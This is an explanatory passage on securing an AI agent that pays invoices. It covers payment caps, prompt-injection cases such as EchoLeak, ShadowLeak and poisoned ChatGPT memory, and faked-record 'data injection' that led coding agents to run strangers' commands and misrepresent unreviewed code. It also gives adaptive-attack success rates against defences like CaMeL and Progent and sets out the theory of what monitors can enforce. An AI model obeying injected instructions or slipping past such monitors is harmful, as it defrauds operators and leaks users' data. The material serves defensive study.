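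The enforcement is predictable, but the translation may be wrong. The formal rules should permit and forbid the same actions as the original request in every situation the agent could reach, but nobody can check this automatically with certainty because ordinary language is ambiguous. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model without validating the result. If that model also reads the supplier's invoice, text in the invoice could influence the permissions. It would be safer to generate the rules from the operator's request alone, before the agent opens the invoice, and keep the hand-written limits in force whatever the generated rules allow.

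Narrow rules can also stop useful work. An agent processing an invoice may find that it refers to a second purchase order that the rules don't allow the agent to read. The system must then either widen the agent's permissions or abandon the task. If the agent can get wider permissions just by requesting them, so can an attacker who controls the agent.

Risk-scored access lets an agent take routine actions more freely than dangerous ones. The agencies recommend requiring several agents to agree on moderate-stakes actions and adding human approval when the stakes are high. A payment system could estimate the expected loss on an invoice by multiplying its amount by the probability that it is false. If that probability is 1%, the expected loss is $4 on a $400 invoice and $50 on a $5,000 invoice. With a $20 threshold, the system would pay the smaller invoice and hold the larger one.

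This delays fewer small payments than treating every invoice alike, but the probability is only an estimate, and an attacker can try to lower it by imitating ordinary invoices. The attacker can also split a claim into 25 false invoices of $200. Each would have an expected loss of $2 and pass, although together they would cost $5,000. The system therefore needs to score the running total for each supplier as well as individual payments.

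Whichever method a company chooses, it should measure both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes legitimate work, because a monitor that rejected every payment would stop all the false ones but be useless. The invoice company could disconnect the payment tool and run 1,000 genuine past invoices and the 800 false ones from its acceptance check through each set of rules. If one set of rules blocked all 800 false invoices but also held 200 genuine ones, the same rate in normal use would send 400 invoices a month to the clerks. The company could then judge whether the extra protection was worth the clerks' time.

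### Setting a cap

A cap limits the damage from failures that the other rules miss, including ones that nobody predicted. The invoice agent spends an average of $40,000 a working day. Suppose the monitor enforces a daily cap of $60,000 and the company takes three working days to discover a problem. The most it could lose in that time is:

3 × $60,000 = $180,000

This is the worst case, in which false payments use up the whole cap. If genuine payments continued at $40,000 a day, only $20,000 a day would be left for false ones, and the loss would be at most $60,000. Without a daily cap, the bank balance might be the only limit.

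The $180,000 figure depends on the monitor adding up payments over the previous 24 hours. If the total resets at midnight instead, a fraud that runs from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday can use four days' allowances, or $240,000. The monitor also needs to block payments at weekends, when nobody is looking for problems. If the company runs three copies of the agent, they must share one total, because a separate $60,000 cap for each copy would raise the possible loss to $540,000.

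The $1,000 cap on each payment doesn't reduce the $180,000 an attacker could take in three days, because the attacker can make 180 payments of $1,000. A cap on the total paid to each bank account is more useful against a single fraudster. If the company has 800 suppliers, the average supplier bills $1,000 a month. A cap of $2,000 per account over any five working days would rarely affect a supplier of that size, although the largest suppliers would need higher limits. An attacker would then need 90 accounts to take that much in three days. The account cap works only if the agent can't add accounts to the register.

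A lower daily cap reduces the possible loss but can delay genuine payments. Suppose invoices in a typical month total $35,000 a day for 12 working days, $40,000 a day for the next four and $55,000 a day for the last four. The average is still $40,000. The table shows the effect of different caps if nobody pays the excess by hand.

| Daily cap | Largest loss in three days | Genuine payments waiting at the end of the first month | Time to clear them |
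|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $180,000 | None | None |
| $50,000 | $150,000 | $20,000, or about 50 invoices | 2 working days |
| $45,000 | $135,000 | $40,000, or about 100 invoices | 4 working days |
| $40,000 | $120,000 | $60,000, or about 150 invoices | 12 working days |
| $35,000 | $105,000 | $100,000, or about 250 invoices | Never; the backlog grows by $100,000 a month |

Lowering the cap from $60,000 to $50,000 would cause short delays at the end of the month. At $40,000 the company would spend more than half of the next month catching up, and below that it could never catch up because the cap would be lower than its average bills. The company could let a clerk release payments above the cap, but if this happened every month, the clerk might start approving them without looking.

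Finding problems sooner can reduce the possible loss without delaying genuine payments. At the original cap, finding a problem in two working days instead of three lowers the largest loss from $180,000 to $120,000. Lowering the cap to $40,000 has the same effect but leaves about 150 invoices waiting at the end of the month. Checking the accounts every day takes staff time, but for this company it is probably a better use of that time than handling the backlog.

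An attacker can use even a well-chosen cap to disrupt the company. Someone who gets $60,000 of false invoices paid early in the day uses up the daily allowance, which blocks every genuine payment until some of the allowance becomes available again. The company could reserve $50,000 of the allowance for established suppliers and leave $10,000 for accounts added in the past month. False invoices from new accounts could then use up only the $10,000, and most genuine suppliers would still get paid.

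## Keeping hostile content from steering the agent

A payment cap limits what a hostile invoice can cost, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the invoice steer the agent. Nobody has found a reliable way to prevent this inside the model. The more promising defences are designed on the assumption that some hostile text will get through, and they restrict what it can affect.

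### Why models confuse data with instructions

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection. Many websites build database commands, written in a language called SQL, by inserting whatever a visitor types into a prewritten command. If the visitor types SQL, the database may run it. A stranger could then use a search box for supplier names to read or change the whole database.

Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and the database determines what the command will do before inserting the text. It then treats the text only as a value to search for, whatever the text contains.

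David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that nothing in how a language model works separates instructions from data. The model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can put markers around outside material and train the model to ignore instructions between them, but this only makes the model more likely to ignore them. In the post's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text instructing the model to approve the candidate.

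The post concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. It describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by checking whose authority is behind each request, but language model developers can only make confusion less likely and less harmful. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the NCSC advises that the task may not suit a language model.

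Another difficulty is that agents sometimes should follow instructions they find in outside material. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of an agent that has to summarise a software issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and reads that one too. Tool documentation also consists of instructions from outside. In their view, whether a new instruction is a useful change of course or an attack depends on where it came from and how much it changes what the agent is doing.

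Invoices often contain legitimate instructions, such as "quote this reference with your payment". Suppliers also change banks, so "please use our new account" can appear in a genuine invoice. A model can't determine from the wording whether the supplier or a fraudster wrote that request, so someone has to check with the supplier.

### EchoLeak and poisoned memory

In 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything.

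The attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot retrieved the email, it followed the instructions, collected other data it could access, and put that data into an outgoing request the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

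Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring only its own computers could have missed the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

Both attacks needed an assistant that could read private data, read a stranger's text and send information out. The invoice agent can do all three. It has no email account or web access, but a bank transfer usually carries a short reference that the recipient can read. A hijacked agent could put another supplier's price there. The reference monitor can prevent this leak by filling in the payment reference itself.

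A successful injection can also outlast the task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac, which could save "memories" about a user for later conversations. A hostile document or website got the app to save the attacker's instructions as a memory. From then on, the app sent the user's new conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in requests for an invisible image. Closing the original document didn't stop this, because the app treated its memories as a record of the user's own preferences.

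The invoice agent's saved notes on suppliers have the same weakness. If a hostile invoice gets the agent to write "new bank details confirmed by phone", the agent will load that sentence next month as its own observation. The company could restrict notes to fixed fields, such as the date and amount of the last dispute, and record which invoice each note came from. The software should treat a note based on an invoice as untrusted, however long ago the agent saved it. If the company later finds that an invoice was hostile, it can delete every note that came from it.

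### Training, filters and detectors

Developers have tried to make models resist prompt injection by training them on examples of attacks, marking which parts of the text to trust, repeating the user's request after the outside material, or having a second model look for suspicious text.

Many researchers test these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated tasks for agents. The original version had 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email or making bank transfers, and 629 security tests. In a security test, the material the agent reads for its task contains an attacker's instructions. Ordinary software then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as transferring money, so the score doesn't depend on another model's judgment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks in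 AgentDojo.

Many defences did very well on such tests, but the tests used attacks that were fixed in advance. A real attacker can study a defence, see what fails and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted in this way. Ten dealt mainly with prompt injection, and the other two with users trying to get forbidden answers out of a model. The researchers used automated methods that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and improved it. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

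| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the text so the model can tell what to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside material | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector looks for hostile text | Over 90% |
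| PIGuard | As above | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a subset of scenarios, the human participants together beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

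These numbers probably overstate what an ordinary invoice fraudster could do. Nasr and colleagues assumed a lot of computing power and sometimes gave the attacker the detector's confidence score after each attempt. They wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how many resources that would take. But a fraudster still gets some feedback by seeing which invoices the company pays. The researchers still consider detectors, which are cheap to add, useful against unsophisticated attacks.

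Filters that block known phrases are weaker still, since attackers can keep rewording an instruction. The NCSC post advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Models have improved since then. Choi, Kim and colleagues ran 935 of AgentDojo's instruction attacks against an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with no extra defence, and only 0.2% succeeded (*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, 2026). According to Shim, Karim and colleagues (*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, 2026), OpenAI reports that its later GPT-5.6 Sol has one-sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a model it had in use four months earlier. That ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying failure rates, because it would be the same for a fall from 60% to 10% as for one from 0.6% to 0.1%.

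Repeated attempts give a less comfortable picture. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, come from adaptive attacks on coding agents. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, report them as follows:

- 4.7% of attacks succeeded with one attempt.
- 33.6% succeeded within ten attempts.
- 63.0% succeeded within a hundred attempts.

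Narisetty and colleagues describe this as a failure probability that climbs toward certainty, which seems too pessimistic. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, about 38% of attacks would succeed within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The actual figure for a hundred attempts is 63%, which suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Even so, someone who can send one invoice can usually send a hundred, so 63% is far too high for a system that pays money.

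### How CaMeL handles a changed bank account

If the model can't reliably ignore hostile text, the system around it can keep that text from influencing important decisions. Information-flow control does this by labelling data with its origin and sensitivity, then restricting where the data may go and what it may influence. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, applies this idea to agents and also builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that plans and another that reads untrusted material.

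*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works. Suppose the company rebuilt its invoice agent this way, and invoice 4417 for $400 contained a request to pay a new bank account.

1. A planning model receives the company's task and a list of tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the supplier number, order number and amount, finds the purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account in the register, and pays if the invoice and order agree.
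2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It opens the invoice and labels the contents as untrusted.
3. A second model reads the invoice. This quarantined model has no tools and can only return the fields that the program requested. The request for a new account might distort one of those fields, but it can't add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter stores each field with a label recording where it came from. It fetches the purchase order and the bank account from the company's records and labels those too.
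5. Before paying, the interpreter checks the company's security policy, which says that the account number must come from the supplier register. It does, so the interpreter pays the usual account.

The new account number never reaches the payment tool because the plan didn't ask for it. The labels matter when the plan is flawed, for example if the planning model writes a program that takes the account number from the invoice. The quarantined model would then return the fraudster's number, and every step would run as planned. Using two models alone wouldn't prevent the theft, but the interpreter would refuse the payment because the number is labeled as coming from the invoice.

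CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so a bad plan may run for some time before the interpreter blocks it. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension called CaMeLoT that checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps the paths the plan's code could take and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the problem to the planning model, which can try again. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

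It can also enforce rules about the order of events or what must eventually happen. For example, the invoice company could require that every disputed invoice eventually reaches a clerk, which a check on individual payments can't guarantee.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive. For an agent that pays $400 invoices, the added security is probably worth the higher cost and the lower success rate.

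This protection can also stop leaks that a sandbox would allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can still send out confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow the email tool but block that message because of where its contents came from. The same paper warns that CaMeL's use of Python, even in a restricted form, makes strong guarantees harder to establish.

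### FIDES and simpler designs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which also labels data and checks the labels before the agent acts. Separate labels record how far the system can trust the data and who may see it. FIDES can also hide selected information from the model that plans the task. In tests on AgentDojo, it performed a wide range of tasks securely with what its developers call a "modest loss in utility".

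All such systems depend on correct original labels. A clerk might paste text from a supplier's email into the agent's instructions, and the software would then treat it as the company's own words. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that in FIDES as deployed, data counts as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be a safer default.

An organisation can get some of the same protection without tracking every value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes several ways to build agents so that untrusted material, once an agent has taken it in, cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. Fixing the plan first is one of them. General-purpose agents probably cannot offer reliable guarantees with current language models, according to the paper, so its designs give up some flexibility. That suits the invoice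 agent, which does one job.

The NCSC post recommends an even simpler version, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, a model that has just read an invoice emailed by a stranger shouldn't be allowed to make payments from the company's account, because the stranger isn't allowed to.

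Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved what this kind of restriction can achieve. He compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can't use an injection to learn anything that the imaginary one wouldn't also reveal. An agent that sends its user's calendar to anyone requesting a meeting can pass this test, because the user wanted that.

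Dongol showed that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently removes every tool an injection could use. The proof covers any model, however susceptible to injection, provided that each injection causes a single action and the model's decisions about when to obey don't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. If the agent instead reads a hostile email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send messages, it may already have sent the secret out.

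The invoice company can use this result only in part. Its agent has to pay after reading the invoice, so the system can't remove the payment tool. The company could instead let one agent read invoices and have separate software make the payments. The proof also covers only information leaks, so it doesn't apply to an agent that sends money to a fraudster without revealing any secret.

Human approval can similarly fail when it is too broad. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the system records only that the agent may send one message. An injected instruction then causes the agent to use that permission to send private data instead. Approval is safer when it covers the exact message. For the invoice agent, a clerk should therefore approve the exact amount, account and invoice for each payment.

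### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels that protect a system by marking data as untrusted can spread so far that the system stops working. When software combines trusted and untrusted data, the safe choice is to label the result untrusted. Anything calculated from that result gets the same label, and after enough steps the label may cover almost everything the agent uses.

One of CaMeLoT's sample rules would stop the invoice agent from paying any invoice. The rule forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount came from untrusted material, and the amount on an invoice always does. The company could change the plan to pay the amount on the purchase order, but a clerk would then have to handle invoices with a legitimate delivery charge.

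The bank account is a subtler problem because it comes from the trusted register, but the agent looks it up using the supplier number on the untrusted invoice. If that lookup makes the account untrusted too, the rule blocks every payment. If it doesn't, a false supplier number could send the money to the wrong registered supplier. A sensible exception would accept the account after ordinary software confirms that the supplier, order and delivery all match. Someone has to write that exception, and an error in it could again let an attacker misdirect payments.

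Untrusted text can influence an agent's action without supplying any of the action's details. For example, an agent might pay a fixed deposit whenever an invoice contains the word "urgent". The amount and account come from the company's records, but the sender of the invoice decides whether the payment happens. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, and a system that tracks only copied or calculated values will miss it.

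Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL in a strict mode that also tracks implicit flows. It completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the agent without extra defences. They used a different model from the earlier CaMeL tests and added rules about what the agent could tell its user, so the result doesn't contradict the smaller loss reported before. It shows that an agent that handles many kinds of work can complete far fewer tasks under the strictest protection. An agent with one repetitive task should lose less, because its developers can write and test the few exceptions it needs.

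### Attacks without instructions

Most of these defences try to stop a model from treating data as instructions. Choi and colleagues showed that an attacker can instead get it to treat untrusted data as trusted, an attack they call agent data injection.

An email tool, for example, gives the model a record containing the sender's address and the message body. The mail service supplies the address, while the sender writes the body. An attacker can write a body that looks like the start of another record from a trusted colleague. Ordinary software follows exact rules about where each field ends, so it would treat all of this as part of the body, but a language model may read it as a second, genuine email, even if the imitation is imperfect.

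The researchers demonstrated the attack on several commercial agents. In one case, a stranger's comment on a software project appeared to come from the person in charge of it, and coding agents ran the stranger's commands. In another, a proposed change to a program came with a fake record showing that the agent had already inspected the code. The agent didn't look at the real code. It asked the user for approval before accepting the change, but its explanation relied on the fake record and made the change appear safe. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

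Choi and colleagues then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and tried them against different defences. Every agent used GPT-5.2.

| Defence | Data-injection attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| A filter that looks for hostile instructions | 50.0% |
| A second model that checks whether actions fit the user's task | 45.4% |
| A plan fixed in advance | 40.7% |
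| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL's two models without tracking of data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal tracking | 23.1% |
| Progent, which limits each tool call | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

Instruction attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against any of these defences. The filter caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks but none of the 108 data attacks. The second model approved 94 of the 108 data attacks because the agent was still doing the task its user had requested, though with false information.

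The result for CaMeL with normal tracking was partly due to a bug. The software dropped the untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted a value, so later checks treated the value as safe. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. A corrected version might do much better, but the bug shows that a sound design can fail in practice.

Random codes have the lowest overhead of the more effective defences. The software adds a short code to each genuine field name, so an attacker who doesn't know the code can't convincingly fake one. With the codes in place, the agent still completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks. The codes worked less well when the agent had to add up a whole list, because it often counted the fake entry too. An agent totalling a supplier's unpaid invoices could include a fake invoice in the same way.

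In the obvious version of this attack on the invoice agent, an invoice imitates a delivery record. The model may accept the imitation if it decides whether the goods arrived, but the imitation has no effect if ordinary software fetches the delivery record from the company's database. The same check helps with false claims, such as a bill for ten boxes when eight arrived. Labels can show who made a claim, but the company still needs its own records to check whether it is true.

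Attackers can also extract secrets through requests that look like normal work. Shim and colleagues tested an agent instructed to verify a person's identity and get consent before sharing private information. The earlier attacks this defence was built to resist obtained 1.9 to 3.0% of the protected items. Three new attacks, none of which used prompt injection, obtained 43.8 to 75.6%.

In one attack, an outsider shares a list that mixes real and invented private facts and asks the agent to tidy it up. The agent refuses to delete the true entries, revealing which ones they are. If the invoice agent answered email, a supplier could try this by sending it a list of rivals' supposed prices and asking for corrections. The agent wouldn't have written any secrets, so a filter on its messages would find nothing.

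Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the model detects a privacy problem. Against an attack disguised as work on a shared document, it reduced leaks from 52.2% to 0.5%. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, close to the 75.9% with the best of the other defences. FlowSeal still uses a language model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, but that model's input excludes the conversation in which the attacker made the request.

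Hostile content can cause harm even if every action the agent takes is safe. CaMeL, for instance, isn't designed to stop a hostile document from producing a misleading summary. If the invoice agent repeats an invoice's claim that a supplier "has an excellent payment history", the clerk may approve a bad payment even though the agent made no unsafe tool call.

### Testing a defence outside the model

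Developers first tested CaMeL, FIDES and Progent mainly on static attacks, the same method that had made the defences inside models look strong. Fixed software rules should be harder to beat than a detector because persuasive wording has no effect on them, but researchers have only begun to test this against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Narisetty and colleagues did so with Progent, which gives an agent a list of permitted tool calls and checks every call against it. The check is ordinary software, but a language model writes the list and can extend it during a task. The researchers attacked that model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised.

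The test used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and ran three groups of AgentDojo tasks three times each. On average, 25.8% of ordinary attacks succeeded without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. One group had no successful attacks under any condition, which lowers all three averages. Without that group, they would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers tried only one style of attack, and they suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey it. They tested only eight user tasks in each group. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and the company behind it, LaunchSafe, develops security tools that use the same approach. Progent's own developers had reported similarly low rates, roughly 0.5 to 4.2%, for their adaptive attacks.

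In the data-injection tests, however, 22.2% of attacks got past Progent. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But data injection can succeed by putting false information into an action that the rules already allow. Narisetty and colleagues say they haven't tested attacks that stay within permitted actions, or attacks that a computer optimises using full access to the model.

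Progent also made the agent less useful. Under attack, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it. With Progent, it also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A company with one repetitive job can avoid much of this by writing its rules by hand, which also removes the language model that the attack targeted.

The invoice company's 800 false invoices are also a fixed test, so passing it is weak evidence that the agent can resist an attacker who learns from failure. The company could ask someone who knows the agent's rules to spend a few days trying to beat them, with the payment tool disconnected. That person should see which invoices fail and be free to rewrite them. The company should also watch for repeated attempts once the agent is live. As David C points out, attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, so a run of blocked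 requests linked to one supplier may be the earliest sign of an attack.

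## Why limits do not ensure that the agent does what was meant

Suppose the invoice agent resists every attack that a determined tester can think of. It may still pay bills the company doesn't owe and leave genuine ones unpaid, all without breaking a rule. The argument that limits can't prevent this runs as follows:

1. A limit names actions the agent must not take, such as paying more than $1,000 at once.
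2. A monitor can check an action against the limit when the agent requests it, using the request and the company's records.
3. What the operator wants is mostly an outcome: suppliers get the right money on time and keep delivering. Whether a payment contributes to that depends on its context, including things nobody thought to write down.
4. Part of the outcome lies in the future, where a monitor can't look. Part of it depends on judgments that nobody has turned into a test a program can run.
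5. An agent can therefore stay within every limit and still fail to do what its operator meant.

The fourth step needs the most support. Computer scientists have worked out the point about the future mathematically, but the point about judgment rests on examples and on the fact that no method is known.

### Safety and liveness

A run of a program is the sequence of states the program passes through. A property is a set of acceptable runs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave exact definitions of two kinds of property that Leslie Lamport had described informally in 1977.

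A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run breaks the property, it does so at an identifiable step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Write P for the property, σ for a run and σᵢ for the run's first i steps. P is a safety property if:

whenever σ is not in P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any continuation β

"The agent never pays an invoice twice" is a safety property. A second payment violates it, even if the money is later refunded.

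A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. However badly a run has begun, it can still satisfy the property. P is a liveness property if:

for every finite beginning α, there is some continuation β such that αβ is in P

"The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" is a liveness property. An invoice left unpaid for 400 days doesn't violate it, because the agent could still pay it on day 401.

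"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. A requirement that sprinklers eventually come on after a fire starts is a liveness property, though most people would call sprinklers a safety measure.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Pay each valid invoice exactly once" means paying it at most once, which is a safety property, and at least once, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines one safety property and one liveness property, although one of them may be trivial.

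### What a monitor can enforce

Fifteen years later, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. This describes most reference monitors and firewalls. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, for these reasons:

- The monitor sees only the run in progress, so the rule must judge each run by itself.
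- It can't see the future. If the steps so far break the rule, it has to halt the program, even if later steps would have put things right.
- It has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, so every bad run must go wrong at some definite point.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid for a service. A monitor can forbid the seller's software to do anything except provide that service. But the software can comply by doing nothing, and if the monitor halts it, the customer still won't get the service.

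A more powerful monitor, which can hold back a program's actions and add actions of its own, can enforce some properties other than safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved this in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). Many security researchers had believed that any monitor, however it responded to violations, could enforce only safety properties.

Their method resembles a database transaction. The monitor reports to the program that each step has succeeded, but holds the steps back until they form a complete, permitted sequence, and then carries them all out. The invoice company could use this to ensure that every payment has an entry in its accounts. If the agent requests a payment but never writes the entry, the monitor does not send the payment.

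The method doesn't work when the program needs a response from outside. A monitor can't get a real reply to an email without sending it, and it can't undo the sending. These monitors also can't enforce the general rule that everything opened must eventually close. If new items keep opening before old ones close, there may never be a moment when the whole sequence is complete. For example, a company that receives 100 invoices a day nearly always has new ones arriving before the old ones are closed.

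Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. At the invoice company, the monitor can prevent a payment request, but it can only observe the arrival of an invoice or the passing of a day.

### Four rules for the invoice agent

Suppose the invented company raises its cap on single payments from $1,000 to $5,000 so that the agent can handle larger bills. Anything above $5,000 goes to a clerk. The finance director then writes four rules.

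| Rule | Kind of property | What the monitor needs | Can it enforce the rule by blocking payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than $5,000 at once | Safety | The requested amount | Yes |
| Never split a $9,000 invoice to get under the cap | Safety | A record of earlier payments | Yes, once someone defines "split" |
| Eventually pay every valid invoice | Liveness | The ability to make payments itself, and a test for "valid" | No |
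| Pay only what the company would regard as owed | Safety in form | A test for "owed" | No, because nobody has such a test |

The cap takes one comparison. If the agent requests $5,200, the monitor refuses, and it doesn't need to know why the agent asked.

To enforce the rule against splitting payments, the monitor has to remember earlier ones, because two payments of $4,500 are each under the $5,000 cap. Schneider describes such monitors as automata, machines with a stored state that each step can change. Here the state could be a running total for each purchase order, and the monitor would refuse any payment that would take a total above $5,000. It would block the second $4,500 payment, but the first would already have gone out, and a clerk would have to deal with a half-paid invoice.

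This version of the rule also blocks some honest payments, since two genuine deliveries of $4,500 against one order produce the same total. The company could keep totals by invoice number instead, but a supplier could then send two invoices for one delivery. Both versions only approximate what the finance director wanted, which was to stop people from dodging the clerk's review.

A monitor that only blocks payments can't enforce the third rule, because blocking can't get an invoice paid. If the company replaced "eventually" with "within 30 days", the rule would become a safety property, because an invoice still unpaid on day 31 has definitely broken it. The monitor still couldn't enforce it because, as Schneider points out about a similar deadline, stopping a program doesn't stop time. His theorem shows that every rule a halting monitor can enforce is a safety property, but such a monitor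 can't enforce every safety property.

A monitor that can make payments could pay any overdue invoice on day 29. It would need money in the account and a working connection to the bank, and it would have to decide which waiting invoices were valid. The monitor would then be doing the agent's job, and the company would need another way to check the monitor's decisions.

The fourth rule fails because a monitor can't always tell whether the company owes a bill. Schneider's theorem doesn't rule out enforcing the rule, since paying a bill that the company doesn't owe is a definite bad event, which a monitor could block if it could recognise it. But whether the company owes the money may depend on a discount that a sales representative promised by phone, or on whether two damaged boxes count as delivered. Managers may disagree, and sometimes a court settles the question years later.

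The closest available test of whether the company owes an invoice is whether it matches the purchase order and delivery record. Suppose that in a typical month, 20 of the 2,000 invoices match but aren't owed, and 60 are owed but don't match. At $400 each, a monitor that enforces the matching rule perfectly would still let through $8,000 in wrong payments and hold up $24,000 in correct ones.

### From a wish to a policy

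A security proof shows only that the software enforces the policy. Checking whether the policy matches what people wanted is a separate, unsolved problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

A system can normally guarantee enforcement only if its policy is written in a formal language with exact meanings and covers a known set of actions. Phone apps come close to meeting these conditions, because Android offers developers a fixed list of permissions and most apps do a fixed set of tasks. An agent, however, can combine tools in new ways, visit any web address and take any number of steps. People also give it instructions containing words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on context.

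The instruction "keep suppliers' prices confidential" doesn't specify which fields contain prices, who counts as an outsider, or whether a supplier may see its own price. It also doesn't specify whether the agent may reveal that the company paid $4,000 for ten boxes, which would let anyone work out the price of one. Software needs these details, but an experienced clerk could fill in most of them without consciously thinking about them.

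The paper identifies several research problems that must be solved before software can reliably translate such instructions into policies. Someone has to define the vocabulary, including what "confidential" covers. Restricting how people phrase instructions, such as with a form, might make it easier to check that the policy matches the instruction. The software should also come with a bound on how far its policy may depart from the instruction, and should be able to revise the policy as the task changes. No existing system does all of this.

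Even a simple rule can fail if one of its terms is defined too narrowly. Schneider gives the example of a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if "send" covers every way of sending, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The `ping` command that leaked secrets from Claude Code was one such way.

He regards this as an old problem in software engineering. Engineers usually work out what the formal rule implies, try it on particular scenarios or build a prototype, then look for results that nobody wanted. The finance director could do this with 50 difficult invoices, comparing the rule's result for each with her own decision. That would expose some mismatches, but only in the kinds of cases she thought to include.

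Dongol's example of the shared calendar shows that an agent can pass a security test while doing something its user didn't authorise. The user agreed to share her calendar only with people who request a meeting. If an attacker's email tells the assistant to send the calendar without requesting a meeting, and the assistant complies, it still passes the test, because a genuine request would have revealed the same information.

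### Why limits can be tightened step by step

An operator can start with loose limits and add more as it learns, because a new limit doesn't allow anything that the old ones forbade. In March, the invoice company could start capping payments, and in April it could also block weekend payments without weakening the cap.

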